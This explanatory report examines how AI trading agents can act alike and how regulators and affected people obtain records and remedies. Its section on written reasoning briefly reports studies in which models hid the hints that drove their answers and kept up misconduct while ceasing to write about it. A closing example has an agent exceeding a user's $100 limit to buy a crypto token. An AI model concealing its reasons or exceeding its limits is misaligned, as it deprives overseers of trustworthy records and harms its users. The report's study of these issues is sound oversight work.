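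The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. Now the more agents there were, the further the price was from the true value, and the error reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas every order by every model had done so when the commentary was harmless.

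The experiment is harsher than most real episodes of bad news. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the result partly reflects obedience to that instruction. Each condition ran only three times. The paper measures correlation between different models, but each simulated market contained copies of just one, so the simulations don't show that a market with several capable models is riskier than a market with several weak ones. The 2010 crash is a poor precedent for the paper's argument because a single very large sale contributed so much to it.

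In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) put 15 agents in each market, five each from three families of small models (Llama, Qwen and Mistral). They changed only the wording of a company announcement. When a notice of layoffs came with an explanation, the Mistral agents traded on 75% of their opportunities instead of 14%, and their share of all orders rose from 18% to 57%. Across 30 matched markets, the agents went from making 54 more sales than purchases to making 55 more purchases than sales.

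A supervisor who counted the models in use would have found the same variety in both cases. In a larger study of six new events, adding two sentences of opinion shifted an average of 21% of active decisions from one family to another. With different wording, the average was 14%. Which families gained often depended on the event and the wording, so nobody could have predicted the shift from a list of the models.

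The same study contains some of the best evidence that mixing models can help. After an announcement of new shares, markets made up entirely of Mistral agents only bought, and those made up entirely of Qwen agents only sold. In mixed markets, all the orders went the same way in only 4 of 30 cases. Li and Bandyopadhyay caution that the markets they compared also differed in what had happened before the announcement, and their markets were too deep for the orders to move prices much. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that using different models makes little difference.

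### A run on a simulated fund

Agents can also act alike because they have had the same bad experience. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared two kinds of program as investors in a mutual fund (*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, European Central Bank bulletin, May 2026). Each investor decided whether to keep its shares or redeem them for cash. If enough investors redeem, a fund that would otherwise have survived can fail, as in a bank run.

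The Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, all redeemed even when the fund was strong enough to survive without any of them. The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", the same learning error that made Dou and colleagues' trading programs too cautious. Suppose, for example, that redeeming always pays 1, while staying invested pays 2 nine times in ten and nothing when the fund defaults, or 1.8 on average. After one default, a program with a learning rate of 0.5 would lower its estimate for staying from 1.8 to 0.9, and from then on it would prefer to redeem. The error raised the trading programs' profits, but here it hurts every investor. In a real fund, a default would hit all investors at once, so all their programs would learn to redeem at the same time.

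The language models never redeemed when the fund was strong. In the middle range, where staying is best if others stay and redeeming is best if others redeem, their predictions of what the others would do differed, even though the models were identical and had the same instructions. When each agent received its own imprecise information about the fund, these predictions became more similar, and the agents chose the same action. This happens because each agent's information is roughly accurate, so it can be used to predict that the others have received something similar. The Q-learning programs did not use the information.

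Private information made agents act less alike in Hansen and Lee's market, where an agent that follows its own signal will often trade against its neighbour. It made them act more alike in the fund experiment, where agents need a reason to expect the same thing of one another and private information gives them one. The effect of agreement in the fund also depends on what investors agree to do, since the fund is safe if they all stay and collapses if they all leave.

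These experiments conflict less than they first appear to. Language models seem to agree when their shared information points clearly one way, even if it is wrong, and to differ when it leaves the answer open. They don't copy other traders unless someone shows them that copying is profitable. The two mechanisms could reinforce each other if agents that read the same false report started a fall in prices and agents tuned for profit then sold too. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* describes a similar danger in a theoretical model, where shared data, speed and each trader's incentive to sell when others do make crises faster and more severe.

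A firm can reduce herding by changing the guidance it gives its agents, but this would not stop them all from misreading the same report. To avoid that, firms would need to use different sources, or models that interpret the same source differently. They have little reason to arrange this on their own because each wants the best model available, even though the market might be safer if they chose different models.

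### Project Logos

On 4 June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project simulates a financial market in which language-model agents manage portfolios, and compares their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The partners want to learn how the agents interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints, and what makes them act more or less alike. BIS also plans to study how stress amplifies such behavior and to test possible interventions.

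Officials often describe the worry as herding. In April, CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reported that Sarah Breeden had used the word in a letter to Parliament about the Bank's tests. In June, The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026) reported her concern about agents that respond in the same way to similar prompts. This second problem comes from similar reasoning, so an experiment on copying others' trades would miss it. Logos could study both problems if some runs hid other agents' trades and other runs gave each agent different news.

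A simulation allows tests that market data don't. The researchers could run the same month of news twice, changing only the model behind half of the portfolios, and see whether sales spread further. Because they set each asset's true value, they could tell a justified sale from a shared mistake. They could also ask each agent what it would do under several headlines, while a real market shows only the response to the headline that appeared.

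No results have appeared yet. BIS lists the project as ongoing, with a proof of concept and a report to come, and Business Quarter still described it as under way on 27 November.

The simulated agents may not represent deployed ones well. They act as portfolio managers, but in the October survey by the Bank and the FCA, only 2% of firms had deployed agents with broad autonomy. Another 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Real firms also add their own data, instructions and risk limits, which could make their agents more varied than laboratory copies, or less varied if many firms buy the same package. Simulating a portfolio manager that adjusts its holdings every few weeks also provides little evidence about a crash that lasts minutes.

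The partners could check part of this by giving simulated agents real news from a month after the models' training data ended, and comparing their choices with those of firms' own agents. Firms would have to share records of their agents' choices. Without such a check, Logos can show which mechanisms are possible and which remedies are worth trying, but not how likely a crash is.

### Could better models make trading more varied?

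Hansen and Lee take the optimistic view that agents relying on private information may respond to news in more varied ways than people do, which would lower correlation across the market. Richer models, such as language models, might add to this effect because they can take account of a client's goals, a company's accounts and local news. A simple program that sells whenever a price falls by 3% reacts the same way for every firm that uses it, but two funds using language models could reach opposite decisions about the same fall if their goals differ.

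The experiments partly support this view, since mixed populations traded in both directions and uniform ones didn't. They also show that whether it holds depends on the inputs. A richer model that uses the same data feed as the other agents may just find the same pattern more reliably.

To settle the matter, an overseer would need order data that identifies each account and the model and version it uses. She could then compare how similarly pairs of accounts trade after the same news when both use the same model, when they use different models, and when neither uses one. If richer models diversify trading, orders should become less correlated as firms adopt them. But funds with similar strategies may choose the same model, and they would trade alike even without it.

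Outages could help separate the two explanations. Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied trading around ChatGPT outages, and Hansen and Lee cite them for the finding that investors use it enough to affect markets. If the users of one model traded less alike while it was down, and other investors' trading didn't change in the same way, the model was probably causing part of the similarity. Prices after the similar trades would hint at whether the similarity was harmful. A price that stays at its new level suggests the agents understood the news correctly, while a quick reversal suggests a shared mistake or a temporary shortage of buyers.

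Data from calm periods could easily mislead an overseer. Suppose 1,000 agents have a correlation of 0.01 on 249 trading days of the year and 0.5 on the remaining day. Their average correlation over the year is 0.012, but on that one day their combined order is typically 22 times as large as independent agents would produce. The overseer would have to examine days of stress separately, and there are few of them. She may also not know which accounts use AI. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024) quotes the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, on the "scarcity of consistent, representative data on AI usage", a problem that is worse for lightly regulated or unregulated firms.

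## Records, disclosure and access for regulators and researchers

An overseer can examine only what somebody has recorded and she has the right to see. Outcome data, such as public prices or the posts that users saw, are the easiest to get. An order log lists every order that a trading program sent, changed or cancelled. For a feed, the equivalent is an exposure log, which lists every post the platform showed, its position, the estimates used to rank it and the user's reaction. Documentation describes what a system should do and who is responsible for it. Query access lets an overseer run a working copy of the program on inputs she chooses and see how it responds. She may also get the code and the model weights, the numbers a model learned in training.

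### What each kind of access would settle

Suppose a broker's program has to sell 5,000 shares in orders of 500. It sells 20,000 instead, and the price falls from $10.00 to $9.60. A regulator suspects that the program sent the same orders again because confirmations of the trades arrived late. Or suppose a 15-year-old girl on a video platform presses "not interested" on ten videos about extreme dieting, but a week later such videos still make up 30% of her feed. A researcher suspects that the platform has ignored those clicks since its last software update.

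| Access | Question it can answer | The duplicated orders | The ignored clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome data | What did others experience? | A sharp fall in price, seller unknown | Dieting videos stay at 30%, perhaps because she still watches them |
| Order or exposure log | What did the program do, and when? | One account sent 40 orders of 500 shares, but someone may have typed 20,000 | The platform received all ten clicks, yet its estimate that she would hide the next such video stayed at 1% |
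| Documentation | What should it have done, and who was responsible? | It should stop at 5,000; its owner approved a new version the day before | Clicks should reduce similar videos; the firm changed the model on Monday |
| Query access | What would it do with other inputs? | It sells 20,000 if confirmations are a second late and 5,000 if they are on time | Two copies of her account, one without the clicks, get the same feed |
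| Code and weights | Why, and what would repair it? | The program ignores any confirmation that takes more than half a second | The new model no longer reads the field where the app stores the clicks |

The logs rule out many explanations, and the query tests identify the cause in both cases. The firm then needs the code to repair the fault, and an overseer might want the code to find out what else could trigger the fault.

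Code cannot replace simpler records, though. The code would show that late confirmations lead to duplicate orders, but not whether any confirmations were late that afternoon. A query test is reliable only if the copy is the version that ran and the inputs come from the log. Model weights are the hardest to interpret. If the feed's model had received clicks as input but learned to give them little importance, the researcher would learn more from the two copied accounts than from millions of weights. Some statistical audits, such as the regret test for sellers, need only a log, provided it includes the probability of each decision.

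### Order records in the United States and Europe

For American shares, the order log is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC told the exchanges to build it in 2012, after the 2010 crash, and they reported in July 2024 that it was complete. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) explains that the system regulators had before, the "electronic blue sheets", covers only completed trades. An investigator who relied on it would miss a spoofer's cancelled orders, just as Kirilenko and colleagues missed them in their futures data.

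Brokers and exchanges report to the CAT where each order came from, where they routed it, whether anyone changed or cancelled it, and how much of it traded. A central processor links these reports into one history per order. In the example, an investigator could follow all 40 orders from the broker to the market. She could also find the same customer's orders at other brokers, because the CAT gives each customer a code. The CAT no longer has to collect names and addresses, so she would have to ask the brokers for those. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* mentions that the data was used to prosecute an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other people's orders.

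The records still leave out the forecast, instruction or error behind an order. They cover only shares and listed options, so they would not include the 75,000 futures contracts at the centre of the 2010 crash or the government bonds whose prices moved sharply in October 2014.

The CAT plan that the SEC approved in 2016 projected about 14.6 trillion records a year at an annual cost of $55.8 million. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion records, and the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. The law firm Katten's summary, *Declawing The CAT* (2025), lists cost-saving changes that the SEC then allowed. Linked order histories need to be ready only on the fifth trading day, unless regulators ask for them sooner, and the processor may delete data after five years instead of six. The 2026 budget is about $156 million. The delay matters little in an investigation that takes months, but the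 earlier deletion could matter more, since the authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the crash.

The industry has also fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's cost-sharing scheme but left the CAT in place, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2025) reported. The SEC approved a new scheme in March 2026 with its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), and opponents went to court again that month. Under the SEC's November proposal, Congress would fund the SEC's costs of running the system, which would settle the dispute but make the records depend on government budgets. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* adds that the new rule would let only authorised regulatory staff use the data, and only for regulatory purposes. Current reporting duties continue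 while the SEC collects comments.

Under the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation, which has applied since January 2018, firms and trading venues must keep order records for five years and give them to national regulators on request. Firms also report completed trades, and each report identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that executed the trade. High-frequency traders must keep a time-ordered record of all their orders, including cancelled ones. A European regulator could therefore look up which program made a particular sale of 20,000 shares, but would still have to ask the firm why. The EU has no single database of orders, so if the program had used venues in three countries, the regulator would need order records from all three.

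### Descriptions of trading algorithms

A regulator needs documentation to find out what a program was supposed to do. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects firms covered by its algorithmic trading rules to keep one complete inventory of their algorithms and another of their risk controls (PRA, 2018). The entry for each algorithm lists its owner, its approval date, the markets it may trade in and any restrictions. The entry for each control lists its current setting, who may change it, and whether the control blocks orders or only sends an alert. Staff who did not develop the algorithms should review both inventories at least once a year, and the PRA can ask to see them.

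In the case of the duplicated orders, the regulator could use the inventory to check whether the firm had a limit that should have stopped the program, and who had the authority to raise it. This information may be more useful than the code for establishing responsibility. But the inventory is the firm's own account, and an overseer can't tell from it whether the program behaved as described. The PRA also wants firms to treat every variation of an algorithm as a new one and test it separately, which is hard to apply to a program that adjusts itself every day.

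Regulators have considered requiring much more disclosure. An EU draft of October 2011 would have made firms submit a description of their trading strategies at least once a year. Cliff (2011), a computer scientist, considered what such a description should contain in *Regulatory scrutiny of algorithmic trading systems*, a review for the British government. He argued that a regulator needs to know what a program calculates, the steps it follows and the code that carries out those steps, because mistakes can occur in translating one into the next and only the code shows what is really running. His own review mislabels two samples of code as a method that divides each number by n before adding them up, when both add the numbers first and divide once.

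Timing was another problem. A firm could describe its algorithm on 1 January and replace it on 2 January, leaving the regulator with an outdated description for a year. If firms had to report every change instead, the regulator would receive more reports than it could read, especially about programs that learn as they trade.

Cliff's largest objection was that a regulator could not judge whether an algorithm might disrupt a market without knowing how that algorithm interacts with all the others. That would take a simulation of the whole market, which Cliff compared to a national weather service. He estimated it would cost several hundred million euros per country to set up and close to €1 billion a year to run across the EU, and he recommended deleting the requirement.

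The figure is only a rough analogy with the budget of Britain's Met Office, and it applies to the most ambitious use of the descriptions. A regulator investigating duplicate orders needs one program's code. Cliff expected that after a crash the regulator would need details of every program in the market. That may be true of an event like the 2010 crash, but not of a fault within a single firm. The final directive, adopted in 2014, dropped the fixed annual filing and lets national regulators ask for descriptions regularly or as needed. This reduces the volume of descriptions but doesn't make them more accurate.

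### What EU law requires of ranked feeds

No regulator has a log of feeds comparable to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) relies on published descriptions of ranking systems, the platforms' own risk assessments, audits, and access to data on request. Article 27, which requires the descriptions, applies to all but the smallest platforms. The other duties described here apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises these platforms.

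Under Article 27, a platform must state in its terms and conditions the main criteria for its recommendations, the reasons for their relative importance, and any ways users can change those criteria. The platform in the knee-surgery example might write that it favours videos a user is likely to finish or comment on. It would not have to publish the weights, so a reader could not work out why any particular video came first.

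Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the risks they pose to society, for example to elections, public health and children, and how their ranking contributes to those risks. They must keep the supporting documents for three years. Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit of whether the platform has met its duties. The auditor gets access to data and premises, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor could also confirm that a platform had assessed the risk dieting videos pose to teenagers, but not test what happens when a girl clicks "not interested" on one. The public sees the reports only after the platform has removed confidential parts.

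Article 40 lets regulators demand the data they need from the platform, along with an explanation of how its ranking works and how the firm tested it. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) distinguishes two routes for researchers. Article 40(12), in effect since 2023, covers data that anyone can see on the platform. Article 40(4), which took full effect only in October 2025, lets researchers who meet stricter conditions apply through national regulators for data that isn't public. A researcher could use public data to count dieting videos and their likes, but she would need Article 40(4) to find out whom the platform showed the videos to and whether clicking "not interested" had any effect.

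### The decision against X and later cases

The Commission's first non-compliance decision under the DSA, which fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, dealt with public records and addressed ranking only briefly. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, describes the three breaches: misleading blue checkmarks, an inaccessible advertising archive, and restrictions on researchers' access to public data. The Commission noted that X gives replies from paying subscribers more prominence, and that the boost grows with the subscription price, but it used this in its case about the checkmarks.

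The Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released the Commission's detailed reasons in January 2026. According to *Digital Services Act*, an article in the German outlet Netzpolitik, X had approved only about 5% of researchers' requests. The Commission treated a wait of more than two months as undue delay. It also held that researchers who meet the legal conditions may collect public data automatically without the platform's permission. Marsh and Seiling note that the access X provided was no better than a product it sold to anyone for $5,000 a month.

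The decision gave X 90 working days to fix the archive and the data access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X appealed to the EU's General Court, complaining of "grave procedural errors" and bias. The Christian Post's *X challenges $140M fine under Europe's free speech censorship law* reports that three related cases reached the court's docket on 16 February 2026. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X, and the Commission said it would defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Until the court rules, researchers can't be sure that the Commission's reading of Article 40, including on automatic collection, will stand.

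The Commission has also accused Meta and TikTok, in preliminary findings, of making it hard for researchers to get data. Castanet's *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules* reports that Meta disagreed and that TikTok argued the duty to give access conflicts with EU privacy law. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA* announces a settlement on reports of illegal content and complaints about moderation, which are separate from the duty to give researchers access to data.

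A newer case concerns the ranking itself more directly. On 6 November 2026, Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that the EU wanted changes to TikTok's main "For You" feed. The European Commission (2026) included a preliminary finding against TikTok under the DSA in that month's news. TikTok can still contest the finding, so the case doesn't yet establish what the law requires of a ranking algorithm.

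### What published ranking code reveals

Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023, and X released the code of a newer system in January 2026. The 2023 release included the scoring formula's weights as of that spring, such as 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report. Readers could work out that a 1% predicted chance of a report cancelled about a 27% predicted chance of a reply. In the newer system, a model derived from xAI's chatbot Grok predicts how a user will react. The 2026 release listed the reactions that count but left out their weights.

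The knee-surgery example shows how much the missing numbers matter. The man was 15 percentage points more likely to finish the knee video than the wedding, 1 point less likely to comment on it and 0.9 points more likely to hide it. The knee video therefore ranks first only if

0.15 × (weight on finishing) > 0.01 × (weight on comments) + 0.009 × (penalty for hiding)

With the earlier weights of 2, 8 and 20, this comes to 0.30 against 0.26. A reader who has only the code knows the scoring formula but none of these numbers. Even if X published its scoring weights, she would still need the predictions, which depend on the learned model and each user's history. She also has to trust that the published code is the code in use.

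A researcher could use the code to answer some questions that nobody could settle from a feed, such as whether the model receives "not interested" clicks at all or whether a rule favours certain accounts. She would still need donated feeds or test accounts to measure how often an account gets more reach than a chronological feed would give it.

### Written reasoning as a record of a decision

AI agents often write out their reasoning before they act, but this record may not show why they acted. If an agent notes that a company's earnings were weak and then sells 20,000 shares, something else may have led to the sale.

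Experiments from 2025 and 2026 justify some caution about relying on a model's written reasoning. When researchers slipped a hint into a question, models often followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning. In the pricing experiments by Tran and Yu, some models wrote about retaliation that they never carried out. But written reasoning tends to be more informative when a task is so hard that the model has to work through it in writing, and it sometimes reveals misconduct that an overseer would miss by looking only at the model's actions.

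An overseer can test the reason given in the note by changing that input and rerunning the agent. Suppose she runs it 100 times with weak earnings and 100 times with strong earnings, keeping everything else the same. If it sells 90 times in the first set and 88 times in the second, earnings can't have been the main reason. The test requires the model version, its settings, the instructions and the data the agent received. A firm that keeps these, along with a log of every search and order, has a much better record of the decision than the note provides.

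The notes are still worth keeping. If an agent wrote that it would place a large order to mislead other traders and cancel it before it was filled, and then did so, a prosecutor would have evidence similar to the testimony against Coscia. Developers could easily destroy this kind of evidence in training. Researchers found in 2025 that a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may continue the misconduct but stop writing about it.

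### Trade secrets, privacy, gaming and volume

Firms worry that a regulator or researcher will leak their methods to competitors. Cliff thought even the cheapest form of disclosure, copies of a firm's internal paperwork, would need strong confidentiality guarantees. The DSA lets a platform object to a researcher's request that would expose trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide the data or something equivalent. Query access also reveals less than code, although a competitor with unlimited queries could learn to imitate the program.

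Privacy is a stronger objection. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection* quotes SEC commissioner Hester Peirce on people's right to take part in the market "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing". Removing names from the CAT partly meets her concern and hinders investigators little when the suspect is a program, because they mainly need to know which firm ran it. Exposure logs are harder to anonymize, because anyone who saw that half of a man's feed was about knee surgery could guess that he was facing an operation. A platform could keep such logs on its own secure servers, let approved researchers run their analyses there, and release only totals for large groups. This would also partly resolve the conflict with privacy law that TikTok describes.

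Disclosure can also help people game a system. If a platform discloses that it gives replies a high weight, spammers will try to provoke replies. The platform can avoid this by giving the weights to regulators and approved researchers in confidence, though users then have to trust the regulators and researchers. Firms can game their overseers too, as in Cliff's example of the algorithm replaced on 2 January. Requests at unpredictable times would make that riskier, particularly if the firm had to keep every version it used.

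The CAT's 2026 budget comes to about a dollar per million records at the 2024 rate, so storing orders is affordable for a large market. Analysing them all would be much more expensive, but an investigator usually needs only one account's records for one afternoon. Stored copies would also solve part of Cliff's problem with programs that learn. A firm could save a daily copy of the program and a log of its inputs, and give the regulator the relevant day's copy and log if something went wrong, instead of describing each change.

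## How an affected person can contest a result

The saver cannot open the Consolidated Audit Trail, and the man with the knee videos has no exposure log to consult. To contest a result, a person has to notice the harm, identify who is responsible, obtain reasons, show what should have happened, and get a remedy. Failing at any step usually ends the challenge.

One test case is the saver's sale of 200 shares at an average of $8.475. For the other, suppose a physiotherapist posts a video about recovering from knee surgery. Her videos usually reach 40,000 people, but the platform's software wrongly classifies this one as misleading health advice and ranks it lower in people's feeds, so only 900 see it.

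| Step | The saver's sale | The physiotherapist's video |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | Her statement shows the price, probably hours later | Views fall, which could also mean that nobody was interested |
| Identify who is responsible | She knows her broker but not the traders behind the fall | The platform |
| Obtain reasons | The broker can explain how it handled the order, but not why the price fell | The platform owes her reasons if it was enforcing a rule |
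| Show what should have happened | Easy for an absurd price, hard for a merely bad one | She can show that the video broke no rule |
| Get a remedy | Cancellation, if her broker can apply and does so in time | The video regains its place, but the lost views are gone |

### Cancelling a bad trade

American exchanges can cancel a trade if its price was obviously wrong. Under Nasdaq's *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2022), only members of the exchange, such as brokers, can request a cancellation, and they must do so within 30 minutes of the trade. Nasdaq may accept requests about some extreme prices for up to an hour. It usually decides within 30 minutes of the complaint, and at the latest before trading opens the next day. A saver who reads her statement that evening is too late, and she couldn't have made the request herself. Her broker might also lack grounds to make it, because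 the procedure is for members whose orders reached the exchange by mistake, and her stop-loss order worked as she had instructed.

Nasdaq normally compares the disputed price with the last trade before it. The required gap depends on that earlier price:

| Price of the last trade | Gap in regular hours | Gap before and after regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
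| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |

These thresholds now seldom matter during the regular trading day, when most shares can trade only within price bands, a moving range around recent prices. Since 2022, nearly every trade inside the bands has stood. Nasdaq still reviews trades in securities that the bands don't cover, such as warrants. It also reviews trades made while the bands were unavailable, after a trading halt had begun, or outside the bands because of a fault in the exchange's systems. It can also correct a wrong reference price, for instance after a bad first trade in a new share.

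Working bands would probably have prevented the saver's worst sales. Suppose the bands did not apply to her shares and the last trade before hers was at $9.50. Nasdaq could then cancel only sales at $8.55 or less. Her sales of 50 shares at $9.40 and 50 at $8.90 would stand, but Nasdaq could cancel the sale of 100 at $7.80. She would return $780 and get back 100 shares. At the price ten minutes later, $9.90, those shares would be worth $990, so the cancellation would undo $210 of her $285 loss.

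She would get nothing if the same thing happened in a general crash. When the disputed trades involve 20 or more securities within five minutes, the threshold rises to 30%, so any trade above $6.65 stands. Even without a crash, her broker might hesitate to file a complaint, because Nasdaq charges a member $250 for each unsuccessful one after the first two in a month, which is more than she stood to recover.

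The argument for letting such losses stand is that the buyer has also relied on the trade. Suppose a dealer bought her 100 shares at $7.80 and resold them at $8.50 for a profit of $70. If the exchange cancelled only the first trade, the dealer would have to buy 100 shares at $9.90 to deliver to its customer, and would lose $140. Dealers who feared this would offer less in a falling market, when sellers most need buyers.

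Fixed thresholds also limit favouritism. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at least 60% away from earlier prices, so an investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price bore the whole loss. Later that year they adopted rules that gave their officials less discretion. In a 2022 Federal Register notice, Nasdaq argued that price bands protect investors better than cancellation because they prevent bad trades. That is a good argument for orderly markets, but it doesn't help someone who loses 9% because a broker's program malfunctioned, since the test depends only on the price, regardless of who caused it.

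Brokers often send small investors' orders to dealers outside the exchanges, where different rules apply. Under *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, officers of FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokers, review such trades mostly on their own initiative. A broker may ask for a review only if its own technical fault caused a trade outside the price bands, and it must certify this. FINRA generally follows the exchanges' decisions on trades at similar prices and times. An investor whose order went to a dealer therefore depends on someone else having complained about a similar trade on an exchange.

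The short deadline would be even harder on people who trade at night. Nasdaq has proposed a night session that its cancellation rule would cover, according to a notice on the site Bureauify. If the 30-minute limit applied there, a broker would have to complain about a 3:00 a.m. trade by 3:30, probably before the customer woke up.

The saver can still complain to her broker, which has a duty to seek the best terms reasonably available, and take the dispute to arbitration if necessary. She would have to show that another venue was offering a better price when the order arrived, which public quotes could prove. If prices had collapsed everywhere, she would have no claim against the broker, and the traders who withdrew their bids owed her nothing.

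### Reasons and appeals for a demoted post

The physiotherapist has stronger rights under the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 17 requires a platform to give a user a statement of reasons when it restricts her content because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. Restrictions include removal and demotion in a feed. The statement must identify the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule the platform applied, whether software made or helped make the decision, and how to appeal.

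If the platform complies, this completes the first three steps at once. If she is told that her video broke the rule on misleading health advice, she knows that the low number of views was not an accident and has something specific to dispute. She could reply with the medical guideline she based the video on.

Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must not leave the decision on her complaint entirely to software. By the European Commission's count, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in roughly the first two years of these rules, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. Users who think they have a good case are more likely to complain, so the 30% figure can't be taken as the error rate for all restrictions.

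If the platform refuses, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform pays the fees if she wins, and she doesn't have to cover the platform's costs if she loses, unless she acted in bad faith. The Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

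The 52% includes some reversals that don't show the platform misjudged the post, because Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, finds for the user by default when a platform fails to send it the disputed content. The decisions aren't binding, so a user may win without getting her post back. The small number of disputes suggests that few people go beyond the platform's own complaint system. Winning after 90 days would also be worth little to a user whose video was about that week's news.

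### What the ranking left out

These rights depend on why the video fell in the ranking. Suppose it had a score of 1.10 and the platform cut that by 80%, to 0.22, because the video broke a rule. The physiotherapist would be entitled to a statement of reasons. If the model had instead scored the video 0.22 because it predicted that few people would finish it, she wouldn't be, because nobody had applied a rule to her content. In both cases she would see only that her audience had disappeared. A platform could also build a suspicion of low quality into its ordinary scoring formula and call the result ranking, and an overseer would need the scoring records to tell the effect of that suspicion from ordinary ranking.

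The man facing the operation is worse off still. Her video might have been the most useful one for him, but he doesn't know what he missed, and the platform doesn't have to give him a statement of reasons because Article 17 protects the person who posted the video. He could complain under Article 20 if he had reported a post as illegal and the platform had left it up, but not because his feed contained too little good medical advice.

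A user can switch to a feed that doesn't use profiling, and can complain to a national regulator if a large platform fails to offer one. A right to contest each omission would be unworkable, since a feed with ten places leaves out thousands of posts and every creator could claim one of the ten. A more practical right would let users ask why a whole subject, such as surgery, takes up half their feed, and reset the prediction behind it.

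### When data protection law requires an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions that software makes about a person without real human involvement, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles her to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

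In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a loan applicant whom a bank had rejected after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either firm, because the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA claimed it hadn't made a decision.

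In February 2025 the court addressed what counts as an explanation, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of her credit score. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm objected that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the firm's interests against hers.

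An explanation for the knee video could be short: "We put this first because you watched two similar clips. Without them, it would have been second." This is more useful than the list of weights, and the platform could produce it by running the ranking again without the clips.

But the man probably has no right to it under Article 22, because the order of three videos rarely affects anyone as much as the refusal of a loan. A creator whose living depends on the feed has a better case. In 2024 an Amsterdam court applied Article 22 to X's restriction of an account that Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, used for his work. X had made the account harder to find without properly telling him why. The ruling helps professional creators argue their case, but it doesn't make every demotion a significant decision.

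Article 22 of the GDPR fits most trading decisions badly. The exchange matched the saver's order by price and time, and the buyers didn't know who she was, so nobody made a decision about her as a person. A pension fund has no rights under the GDPR because it isn't a natural person. Article 22 is more likely to apply when a broker's software refuses someone an account, perhaps because of another firm's score, or closes her positions because she has borrowed too much. In the second case, the broker could argue that its contract required an automated decision. She could then ask for human review, but the shares would already have been sold and the only remedy would be money.

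In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new text would make clear that a firm may use an automated decision to enter into or perform a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would weaken one argument against automation but keep the rights to human review and an explanation. Until Parliament and the member states adopt a change, the current wording and both rulings apply. The EU's AI Act also gives a right to an explanation, but only for systems on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes credit scoring but not social media feeds or trading algorithms.

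### Who answers for an AI agent

Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to buy shares in large companies and spend at most $100 per order. The agent buys $900 of an obscure crypto token, which then loses half its value. The customer can easily see the $450 loss, but any of four parties, including the customer, could be to blame.

| Party | What it controlled | Obstacle to making it pay |
|---|---|---|
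| User | The instruction, and the decision to connect the agent | None, since the loss stays with him unless someone else is liable |
| Developer | How the agent turned the instruction into an order | Terms that exclude liability, and the difficulty of proving a defect |
| Broker | Checks on the order before it left the account | Terms that put the risk of outside agents on the customer |
| Trading platform | The matching of orders | It followed its rules and never saw the instruction |

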